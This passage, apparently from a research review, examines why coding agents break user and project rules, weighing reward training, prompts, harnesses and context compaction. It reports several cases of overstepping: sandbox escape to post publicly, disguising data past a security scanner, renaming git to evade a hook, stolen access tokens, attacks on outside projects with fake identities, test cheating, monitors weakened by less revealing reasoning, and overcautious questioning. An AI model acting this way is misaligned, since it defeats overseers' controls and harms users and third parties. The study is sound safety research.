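Their proposed fix, CALIF, also considers how natural the answer would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. The original model measures this with the average log-probability ℓ of the answer's tokens, given only the request. It also produces two reference answers before training. One responds to the request with the constraint and has score ℓ₀, and the other responds to the request alone and has score ℓ₁. If r is the share of constraints that an answer satisfies, and ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, the reward is

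- r, if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- r + 0.1, if ℓ lies between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and r is above zero
- 0, if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The upper limit is there because models can raise ℓ by repeating predictable phrases. With this reward, average constraint satisfaction rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.6. CALIF therefore kept the answers useful, but with less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on broader instructions, and their results are some of the best evidence that this training can erode general instruction following. When the reward covered only constraints, the trained models beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. For example, Qwen3-1.7B in reasoning mode gained 3.6 points on format requirements, which are closest to the training constraints, but lost about 3 to 4 points each on wording, meaning and usefulness.

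The models in *VERIF* followed broad instructions better after training with a reward that covered style and content as well as format. That wider reward could explain why the two studies' results differ, but the studies also used different models and data.

The same problem could affect a reward for project rules. Suppose the shop agent earns a point whenever tests/ is unchanged at the end of an attempt. It could collect the point by doing nothing at all. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* describes a reward that avoids this:

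R = 1[all protected tests pass] × (share of requested checks passed)

The first factor is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An agent that meets three of four requests without breaking anything scores 0.75. If it meets all four but breaks one protected test, it scores 0. An agent that does nothing also scores 0, because no requested check passes. Developers could add a similar factor for written rules whose violations they can detect.

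### Does the order of training matter?

Developers often train a model for several goals, one after another. Wei, Su and colleagues trained a model on instruction following and maths in both orders and found drawbacks in each. When instruction training came first, the model began to answer maths problems immediately instead of working through them, and it solved fewer even with repeated attempts. When maths came first, the later instruction training sharply reduced the model's maths performance. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier state largely prevented that loss, but it then improved least at following instructions.

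Training on instructions first also limited what the model could learn from maths afterwards. The model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts succeed or all fail. At the start of the maths training, 33.6% of problems had both successes and failures in 32 attempts, but after 20 steps only 1.6% did. The model now failed every attempt at about half of the problems, so the training had almost no successes on them to reinforce.

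A coding agent could have the same problem. If, hypothetically, training on test results left the shop agent obeying "do not edit tests/" in only 0.5% of attempts, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would include an obedient one. Developers would probably have to show it examples of obedience before a reward for obeying could have much effect. In Wei, Su and colleagues' experiments, the lost behaviour had become rare but hadn't necessarily disappeared, so examples might bring it back fairly easily.

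### What changes in coding agents?

Several 2026 studies compare coding agents at the start and end of reinforcement learning, and mostly report more careful work. In *LEGO-RL*, agents reread a file they had edited in 98.1% of runs, up from 73.6%, and ran the tests in 93.6%, up from 85.0%. Malformed tool calls fell from 1.07% to 0.15% of all calls. *CodeMidas* reports that agents made 40 searches and file reads before their first edit, up from 27. These habits help an agent finish its task, so it makes sense that a reward for finishing would strengthen them. None of these figures measures whether the agents obeyed a user's rules.

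The model in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer* also improved, solving 43.4% of tasks on one benchmark of new features, compared with a public score of 31.0% before training. Its training tasks listed restrictions and behaviour that had to stay the same, and the reward enforced them through tests. But in the researchers' own test of the original model, 84% of failed runs on that benchmark broke no protected test, so damage to existing behaviour wasn't the main problem before training. Surge AI both built the training tasks and carried out the study.

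The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, makes the most direct claim that reinforcement learning weakens instruction following in coding agents. It says that reinforcement learning tends to make a model forget system-prompt rules, such as limits on which tools it may use, unless its training also covers instruction following. It also says that over half of the agent tasks earned no reward because the model broke such rules before the coding began.

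This is close to what happens when an agent ignores a rule file, but the section with the claim gives no violation rates from before and after reinforcement learning. The reward described elsewhere in the paper depends on tests, malformed tool calls, time limits and similar checks, none of which detects broken system-prompt rules, so it's unclear how breaking a rule led to a reward of zero. Perhaps the violations made those runs fail in some other way.

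The Laguna developers responded by adding invented rules to the system prompts in their fine-tuning examples, so that the model saw agents obeying rules while solving coding tasks. They report that the model then followed rules better and solved a larger share of tasks, but they again give no figures in that section. If so, an agent can obey more rules without getting worse at coding.

None of these studies measures how often the same coding agent breaks written project rules before and after reinforcement learning. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tests coding agents on rules that accumulate or change over several requests, but it compares finished models. Until someone runs such a test on versions of a model saved before and after reinforcement learning, we can only infer that findings about text constraints apply to repository rules. That inference is a fairly large leap, because a rule against commas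 rarely keeps a model from the right answer, whereas "do not edit tests/" can.

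## How much depends on the prompt, the context and the software around the model?

Outsiders can rarely compare a commercial model before and after reinforcement learning, but anyone can change the prompt or the surrounding software and run the same model again. This makes the context explanation the easiest of the three to test, and some of these changes have large effects.

### Telling the agent what is in scope

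Qu and colleagues built a benchmark called OverEager-Gen to measure how often agents overstep on harmless requests. Its 500 scenarios contain traps, such as a file the user never asked the agent to delete. They did about 7,500 runs across 15 pairings of a harness and a model.

A trap is informative only if a careful agent would avoid it. Qu and colleagues therefore wrote cautious, moderate and aggressive scripts for handling the tasks. If T_c, T_m and T_a are the sets of traps that these scripts trigger, a scenario had to satisfy

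T_c ⊆ T_m ⊆ T_a, with T_c ≠ T_a

In one cleanup task, the cautious script deleted temporary files and triggered no traps, the moderate script deleted an old database file and triggered one, and the aggressive script deleted two whole folders and triggered two. In practice, this condition excluded no scenarios. The researchers rejected only 5 of 505 candidates, all for being duplicates.

A program decides whether a run was overeager by checking a log of the agent's actions and copies of the files from before and after the run. The same log always produces the same verdict. When people rechecked 50 runs, they agreed with 19 of the 25 that the program had flagged and found no overeager runs among the 25 it had not, so up to a quarter of flagged runs may be false alarms.

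Qu and colleagues tested whether a statement of scope makes a difference, using a separate set of 76 hand-picked scenarios. Each scenario had two prompts, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. All these runs used Claude Code.

| Model | Overeager runs with the statement | Overeager runs without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

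Removing the statement raised Sonnet 4.6's number of overeager runs from 3 to 12. The other two models also became more overeager without it, so the statement probably helped. The size of the effect is much less certain, because MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

The effect also shrank in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the wording, files, distractions and traps varied too. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement and 11.8% of those with an explicit one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.78). The hand-picked scenarios may have been unusually sensitive to the statement. The comparison in the larger set was also between different scenarios rather than two versions of the same one, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

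Prompts that explicitly stated what was out of scope didn't always work, either. In one run, GLM-4.6 had such a prompt in OpenHands and still deleted a folder containing a README marked "do not delete".

### One model in four harnesses

The harness made a larger difference in the main set. Qu and colleagues ran three models in all four harnesses:

| Model | OpenHands | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI | Claude Code |
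|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.2% | 6.6% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 4.5% | 13.5% | 13.1% | 12.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the same parameters in every harness, so training alone can't explain why its results ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%. But training may have created the tendency that some harnesses suppress more than others.

In an invented example, one version of a model learned to cheat in training and another didn't. In a permissive harness, the first breaks rules in 30% of runs and the second in 5%, but in a strict harness both do so in 1%. Someone who tested only the first version in both harnesses would find that the harness made a difference of 29 percentage points, while someone who tested both versions in the permissive harness would find that training made a difference of 25. Both would be right, because the rate depends on the combination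 of training and harness.

The results also vary between models in the same harness. In Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more than twice as often as the other two models. Anthropic makes both Sonnet and Claude Code and may have trained the model to act more freely in that harness, but the experiment can't test this.

It isn't clear what made OpenHands so much safer. Qu and colleagues credit it with asking the user before continuing, but their settings turned off confirmation requests in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI. The cause could be its prompt, its tools or some other default. Qu and colleagues also excluded OpenHands runs that timed out. In SNARE, which also counted unrequested files as overstepping, OpenHands had the highest average rate instead of the lowest, so the ranking may depend on the definition used.

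The 27.7% figure is somewhat uncertain. According to the published results, 8.8% of those runs triggered a critical trap, which would be 44 of 500. But the same results include only 14 critical triggers in total, so the rate may come from far fewer than 500 runs.

Agents rarely tampered with tests in any of the harnesses. When Qu and colleagues repeated the benchmark, agents gamed the tests in 1.4% of runs in Codex CLI and in no runs in the other harnesses. Agents could complete these tasks without cheating, whereas the much higher rates in *ImpossibleBench* came from tests that no honest solution could pass. In a related failure in Claude Code, the user asked Sonnet 4.6 to make a failing test pass, and it rewrote the project's login check to let everyone in.

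### Rules that agents never read

A harness loads AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md automatically, but many project rules are in contribution guides and other files that the agent has to open itself. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tests whether agents open these files. Its benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, uses 106 issues from 49 repositories with rules about AI-generated contributions. Some require contributors to disclose AI use or run certain checks. Others ban AI contributions or reserve particular steps for a human.

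Four agents each had to fix an issue, commit the change and write a pull request description. Without any reminder, they opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs, or 3.5%. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened the file.

Yang and colleagues then copied the relevant rule into AGENTS.md, so that the harness loaded it. The table shows how often each agent complied before and after. Each percentage is based on about 25 to 30 runs.

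| Agent | Disclosed AI use | Ran a required check | Declined where AI work was banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode | 23% → 20% | 54% → 46% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex CLI | 17% → 60% | 4% → 8% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 40% → 76% | 92% → 92% | 0% → 10% |
| Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 37% → 77% | 42% → 42% | 0% → 0% |

Three of the four agents disclosed AI use much more often once they were given the rule, so many of their earlier failures came from not having read it. Quoting the rule about checks made almost no difference, although Yang and colleagues' summary lists quoting rules among the measures that help with verification. Naming the broken rule in a message after the run and asking for a correction did help. GPT-5.3-Codex then ran the checks in all 27 cases, so it was evidently able to follow the rule, but having it in AGENTS.md wasn't enough.

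Some disclosures were false, because GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as "Claude". They may have learned this from public commits signed that way, but Yang and colleagues did not test where it came from.

Telling agents where to find the rules doesn't guarantee that they will read them. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) converted the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules that a program can check. They ran four models in two harnesses on 500 tasks. In one version, the prompt gave the web addresses of the policy documents and told the agent to consult them before starting. Agents tried to fetch a document in 28.9% of runs and obtained some policy text in 12.6%. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, such as a harness cutting off long output.

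In the other version, Truong and colleagues put the rules in a local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs. Compliance rose from 55.7% to 64.4% in the mini-SWE-agent harness and from 58.2% to 67.0% in OpenHands. Agents still broke about a third of the rules that applied, so failing to read them accounts for only part of the problem. The two harnesses differed by about 2.5 points, far less than the harnesses in OverEager-Gen did.

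Agents complied with more than half of the rules even when few agents had read any, presumably because their default behavior already matched them. In mini-SWE-agent, they followed 84.0% of the programming style rules without the rules file and 85.1% with it. For git conventions, the file raised compliance from 59.9% to 87.0%. No single default can satisfy every project's git conventions, since Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask prohibits one.

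The overall percentages are approximate. Reviewers accepted 87.2% of the 150 automatic checks they examined, and many checks only approximate the written rule. The difference between the two versions is more reliable, because the same checks scored both.

Researchers can check a session log to see whether a rule was in the agent's prompt when the agent broke it. If it wasn't, they can add the rule and replay the task. Violations that stop were due to missing information, and any that continue need another explanation. In Yang and colleagues' test, many of the disclosure failures would be attributed to missing information, but the failures to run checks would not.

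Training could also affect whether an agent looks for rules. With the same instructions and harness, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to fetch the policies in 75.6% of runs and Kimi K2.5 in 3.6%, so the models themselves must differ. Kimi K2.5 opened the local rule file in 42.6% of runs in mini-SWE-agent and 91.4% in OpenHands, so the harness matters too. Measuring how often a model searches for rules before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training made it less likely to look.

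### Does one rule get lost among fifty?

A rule in the prompt may still compete with many others. In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 679 rule files containing 25,532 rules from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times. They used about 1,500 of those runs to choose 58 bug-fixing tasks that the agent solved only some of the time, so that a rule file could plausibly change the result.

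The agent solved 50.0% of these tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either rules chosen by the researchers or files drawn at random. All seven kinds of rule file beat having none (p = 0.008), which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that rules help regardless of their content. But they compared all seven with the same set of runs without rules, so if that set happened to do badly, every rule file would look useful. In their next experiment, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, close to the rates with them, so the true benefit may be small.

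That second experiment varied the number of rules from 0 to 50. The agent solved between 59% and 67% of the tasks, with no clear trend. This is some evidence that a long rule file doesn't make an agent worse at fixing bugs. However, the researchers measured whether the fix worked, not whether the agent followed the rules, so the agent could have solved a task and still edited a file that the rules prohibited it from changing.

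Some individual rules seemed to matter. When Zhang and colleagues removed "do not refactor unrelated code" from a file of 18 rules, the success rate fell by 20 percentage points, or 7 of 35 tasks. All three rules that appeared helpful were prohibitions. The researchers compare prohibitions to potential-based reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique, but this is only an analogy because they didn't train any models. The result for the refactoring rule would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing 18 rules, so it's too early to conclude that prohibitions work best.

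A longer file can lead to more violations even if the rules don't compete. If an agent follows each rule 98% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of following all of 5 rules but only a 36% chance of following all of 50. If the rules did compete, the agent would follow each one less reliably.

Researchers could test whether rules compete with each other by keeping "do not edit tests/" in the same place in the file and adding unrelated rules after it. They would count only edits to tests/, on tasks where such an edit helps the agent finish. If the violation rate rose from 2% with one rule to 20% with a hundred, most violations with the long file would be due to its length. A trained tendency to break the rule should appear even when it is the only rule. Kimi K3's attempts to bypass a lock despite a clear, relevant rule look more like such a tendency.

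### What disappears when a session is summarised?

When a session approaches the limit on how much text the model can process at once, compaction replaces the history with a summary. The harness usually has the model write this summary, and any rule that the summary omits is no longer in the prompt.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites her case as the motivation for a controlled test. Her post shows that an agent can break a simple instruction, but the test was better suited to finding out whether compaction can be the reason.

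In each of 100 sessions, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the session. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

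That comparison overstates the effect somewhat, because the agent received the "continue" message only after compaction. Comparing sessions by whether the summary kept the rule gives better evidence. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary included the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't (37%). When Wang and colleagues reused the same summaries but repeated the rule in the next user message, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

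The remaining 13 don't necessarily show that the model was inclined to ignore the rule. In one session, for example, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam. Repeating the rule would not remove that misleading description. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which an agent can't distinguish a plan the summariser invented from an established fact. Most of the 29 summarisation prompts it surveyed call for decisions and next steps.

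Wang and colleagues also tested coding sessions containing 126 rules that people had written in GitHub issues. None of the summarisers they tried kept more than 28.6% of the rules. The summarisers were mostly small models or simple methods for cutting text, so the result may not apply to the best commercial agents.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models. The agents had to recreate existing programs under three rules, which prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and basing the new program on the old one. Although the instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted an average of 1.93. Once a summary had lost a rule, later summaries could not recover it.

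The number of rules lost depended heavily on the model. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The researchers forced the harness to compact earlier than usual, so runs had more summaries than most users would see.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user constraints from 44 real SWE-chat sessions. The next compaction summary kept 81%. It dropped only 6.2% of the constraints about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent that forgets a requested feature may find it again in the code it has already written, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch the payment module" may exist only in the conversation. Few of the complaints in Tang and colleagues' study were labelled "context loss", but compaction particularly affects rules that limit what an agent may do.

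Keeping the rules in a list separate from the summary can prevent most of the loss. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect the user's rules during the session and added the list to each summary. The list contained over 90% of the rules in three kinds of simulated session. Agents given the summary and the list chose the compliant answer to a two-option question 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% for agents given only the summary.

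Because the summaries are saved, investigators can check whether they still contained a rule when the agent broke it. In Salle and colleagues' runs, agents began to cheat before the first compaction, while the prompt still contained the rules, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Cheating raised the chance of matching the original program, which fits the reward explanation, although difficult tasks could also have led a model without reward-based training to cheat.

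Training could affect which rules a summary keeps. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model both to do tasks and to write its own summaries. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, omitting "do not edit tests/" from a summary doesn't lower the reward. Training could then teach the model to leave such rules out, and the agent might edit a test because it no longer has the rule.

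### When the harness gives conflicting instructions

The harness can also add instructions. In one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, agents tended to stop early. Whenever the model wrote a message without using a tool, the harness sent it an instruction to take the next step and a note that it had plenty of time left. This makes sense in a benchmark that runs without a user. But if a project rule says to ask before changing the payment module, an agent that stops to ask would get an instruction to keep working.

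This kind of pressure can matter a lot. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could stop and ask for help. OverEager-Gen can't isolate the effect of a conflicting prompt, because its harnesses also differ in tools and other settings. A cleaner test would keep the model, tools, permissions and project rule the same and remove only the sentence that tells the agent to continue. If violations almost disappeared, the conflict between that sentence and the rule would explain most of them. How a model resolves the conflict may still depend on its training, so another model could respond to the same sentence differently.

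The bans in RepoComplianceBench create a similar conflict between a user who wants a fix and a repository that doesn't accept AI contributions. Even after a message quoted the ban and asked the agent to withdraw its work, Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Yang and colleagues suggest that training never rewards agents for stopping, but they didn't test this.

An agent could also have reasonable grounds for finishing the fix. The user had asked for it, and the pull request existed only in a test environment. A real user could still have decided not to submit it. Researchers could remove the conflict between the user's request and the project's ban by having the user say, "If this project bans AI contributions, stop and tell me." If an agent then read the ban and still prepared a pull request, putting the user's wishes first could not explain its behavior, and a trained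 tendency to finish the task would be a more plausible explanation.

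## What do the developers say, and has retraining reduced the problem?

Developers can compare saved versions of a model and inspect its training data and rewards, so they should be able to explain its overstepping better than outsiders can. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the release page for that model, Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" as a limitation and attributes it to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. As a result, the model may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to put more explicit constraints in the system prompt or AGENTS.md.

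Lim and Neo call this explanation speculation, but Moonshot presents it as fact. Moonshot's page includes no experiment to support it, such as a comparison with a version of the model trained on shorter tasks. Moonshot also doesn't say why training on long tasks would have this effect. The model may have earned rewards for finishing them, which is the reward explanation, but it may instead have copied examples of agents that carried on without asking, or had a lot of practice at working with no user to consult.

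According to the abstract of the technical report *Kimi K3* (2026), reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks helped the model work reliably on long tasks. The abstract doesn't mention overstepping.

Moonshot also warns on the release page that Kimi K3's output may become very unstable if a user switches to it in the middle of another model's session. Lim and Neo's independent audit made much the same switch, because it had Kimi K3 continue sessions that Claude Code had started. This could explain part of the difference between Kimi K3 and the two models that stopped bypassing the lock. It can't explain why the written rule helped, because the switch happened both with and without the rule.

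### GPT-5.6 overstepped more than GPT-5.5

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI measured this by replaying its own employees' coding sessions. It removed the final turn from each session and had both models write a new one, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Both models continued the same sessions, so the difference can't be due to users giving Sol harder work.

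Sol took severity 3 actions more often, though still rarely, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model. OpenAI suspects that the increase comes partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings. It also observed that the problem can be worse when the system prompt emphasises persistence. OpenAI doesn't give results from running Sol at a lower setting and with different prompts, which would test both ideas.

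OpenAI says misbehaviour in coding generally comes from a mix of overeagerness to finish and reading instructions too permissively, so that the model treats anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited as allowed. That matches GPT-5.6 Terra's behaviour in Lim and Neo's audit, where a written rule stopped it from bypassing the lock. But OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the model acquired this habit. It also doesn't fit every case. In one internal session, the user specifically named three virtual machines to delete, and when Sol couldn't find them, it cleaned up three others instead.

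OpenAI had little commercial reason to publicise a result that made its new flagship look worse, so the result is more credible. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's blog post about the card, reports that OpenAI's Micah Carroll also called the misbehaviour concerning.

According to the same card, OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts cautioning them not to overwrite users' work. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without the extra prompts, while also making them more autonomous. OpenAI then tested whether models could complete tasks without overwriting changes that someone else had made in the same workspace. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding overwrites and Sol scored 0.83. Both scored 0.44 for avoiding overwrites and also completing the task correctly. If GPT-5.5 had its usual cautionary prompt in this test, the training worked almost as well as the prompt.

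### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it broke an explicit instruction to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's own instructions tell participants to open a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then opened a public pull request.

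The two sets of instructions conflicted, which fits the context explanation. But a person reading both would probably still see that "only to Slack" ruled out GitHub, and the conflict doesn't explain why the agent spent an hour trying to get past a barrier.

OpenAI says that earlier models were less persistent, failed to find a weakness and gave up on the pull request, which suggests that they had also tried to open one. If so, earlier models already tended to follow the wrong instruction, and the new model succeeded because it was more persistent. A developer who counts only completed violations would then see a sudden increase, even if the new model attempted them about as often as earlier ones did.

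In another case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other participants' private solutions. The model disguised what it was sending so the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it for limited use. One change was to train the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, because OpenAI had found that its models were worse at this. OpenAI reports that the training kept the model aligned for longer, which is closer to a causal test than anything Moonshot offers. The result would support the context explanation, because the model had lost track of its instructions, and would also show that training can fix a problem that appears to come from the context. But OpenAI publishes no figures for the effect, so readers can't check the claim.

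OpenAI also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users more control, so it is hard to judge the retraining from what happened afterwards. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. This is evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show whether retraining made the model more willing to follow instructions, because a monitor can stop an agent either way. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but the monitor, the retraining or both could be responsible.

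### Did GPT-6 Astra overstep less?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether a model respects limits:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command | Retrying something similar or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| The environment returns a warning or denies access | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
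| A very hard hacking exercise has an easier, off-limits target nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on that target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Replayed coding sessions from OpenAI employees | An action of severity 3 or higher | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The first three tests are designed to tempt the model, so their rates are much higher than those in ordinary work. OpenAI built the first two after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model on them. It says it didn't create training tasks to imitate the hacking test either, although Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

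If the reward explanation is right, penalties like these should reduce violations, and these results are consistent with that. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the makeup of the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also taught the model what common sense looks like when it works as an agent. Because data, examples and rewards all changed between the two models, and OpenAI doesn't report what each contributed, the measured improvement doesn't show that any particular change caused it.

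In the replayed sessions, the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's 54,218 responses at severity 3 or higher, and 34 of Astra's. This difference is unlikely to be chance. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between about 30% and 70%. The share of sessions with less serious flags also fell, from 19.46% to 13.62%. But flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret access token and used it to read messages.

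The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from each model's written reasoning, and it reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information. This would explain the whole difference between the models only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch a serious violation by Astra as one by Sol. That would be a large drop, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement.

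Astra also wrote that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the replayed sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol even when sessions where either model wrote this were excluded, so openly stated suspicion doesn't explain the result. Such suspicion could still have affected other tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed it in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the improved behaviour may be a warning sign.

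The rate can't be tracked over three generations either. Sol was worse than GPT-5.5 and Astra was better than Sol, but OpenAI used different sets of sessions for the two comparisons and increased its categories of misbehaviour from 6 to 11, so it's unclear whether Astra oversteps more or less than GPT-5.5. Outsiders can't run the comparison themselves because the sessions are private. OpenAI says the sessions are a better guide to risks inside the company than to how the model behaves for customers.

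Results from outside OpenAI were less favourable. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model attacked open-source projects that were not part of the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code as a contribution, created fake identities to deceive developers, and made legitimate contributions to win their trust. The system card gives no rate for Sol on this test, so the result doesn't show whether Astra was better or worse than Sol.

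OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate risk from misuse by people, and says this risk applies during internal development as well as after release. Before Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more than its predecessor, so Astra's improvement doesn't guarantee that its successor will be as good.

### Separating retraining from instructions

In one test, OpenAI ran different models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The models carried out tasks in simulated workplace applications such as email and project management, where ambiguous requests and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. OpenAI counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, deleted data and messages the user hadn't approved.

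| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Adding the policy reduced Sol's rate by more than half without any retraining. Switching from Sol to Astra without the policy reduced the rate by about four-fifths, and adding the policy to Astra made little further difference overall. For unauthorised transactions, the two approaches worked about equally well on their own. The policy lowered Sol's rate from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's rate without the policy was 6.8%.

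These tasks mostly involve browsers and office software, so the results may not carry over to coding. The two approaches also aren't fully separate. OpenAI trains its models to follow confirmation policies, so the same instructions might have much less effect on a model without that training.

In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra attacked outside targets far less often when given an explicit limit. It did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the exercise description didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the description more explicitly prohibited access. Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, and the Institute doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's actions. Still, the difference suggests that the retrained model kept some of the habit OpenAI describes, treating an action as allowed when nothing clearly prohibits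 it.

A team that uses Astra therefore still has good reason to write "do not edit tests/" in AGENTS.md. Because two violations remained, the team also has reason to enforce the rule outside the model wherever a mistake would do serious harm.

### Has cheating on tests declined?

Cheating on tests has been documented for longer than other kinds of overstepping. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, cheated more than newer Claude models when Zhong and colleagues tested them on impossible tasks, but the results can't show whether changes in training caused the difference.

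The problem hadn't gone away by 2026. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol took shortcuts, such as using hidden test cases, so often that METR couldn't settle on a score, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The estimate was 11.3 hours if the shortcuts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A developer that trained a model on similar tasks without noticing the shortcuts would have rewarded a great deal of cheating.

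Astra received fewer flags for reward hacking than Sol in the replayed sessions, and it left the off-limits target alone in the hacking test. It solved 1.3% of those very hard exercises legitimately, so it didn't avoid the shortcut just by giving up every time. But no single test covers the period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Astra. Zhong and colleagues tested models on contradictory tests, METR on long tasks and OpenAI on a planted target, and a model could improve on one while getting worse on another.

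Anthropic has also reported overstepping unrelated to passing tests. Lim and Neo quote its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which mentions "rare instances of attempts to circumvent restrictions" in pursuit of some version of the user's goal. In one instance, a hook blocked git, and the model got around it by calling the program under another name. Like OpenAI, Anthropic found such cases by monitoring its internal traffic. The quoted description calls them rare but gives no rate to compare with earlier Claude models or with OpenAI's figures.

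### When caution costs too much

Retraining could reduce overstepping simply by making an agent more timid, and some of OpenAI's tests would not detect this. In the test with a blocked command, a model passes if it finds a safer alternative or ends the task, so an agent that gave up at every obstacle would get a perfect score. Similarly, the workplace test results show how often something went wrong, but not how often the models finished their work or asked unnecessary questions.

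Training can also make an agent too cautious. Cursor's Composer model learned to ask questions to avoid penalties for bad edits. The combined score in the GPT-5.6 card is a better defence against this, because an agent earns credit only if it both protects the user's changes and completes the task.

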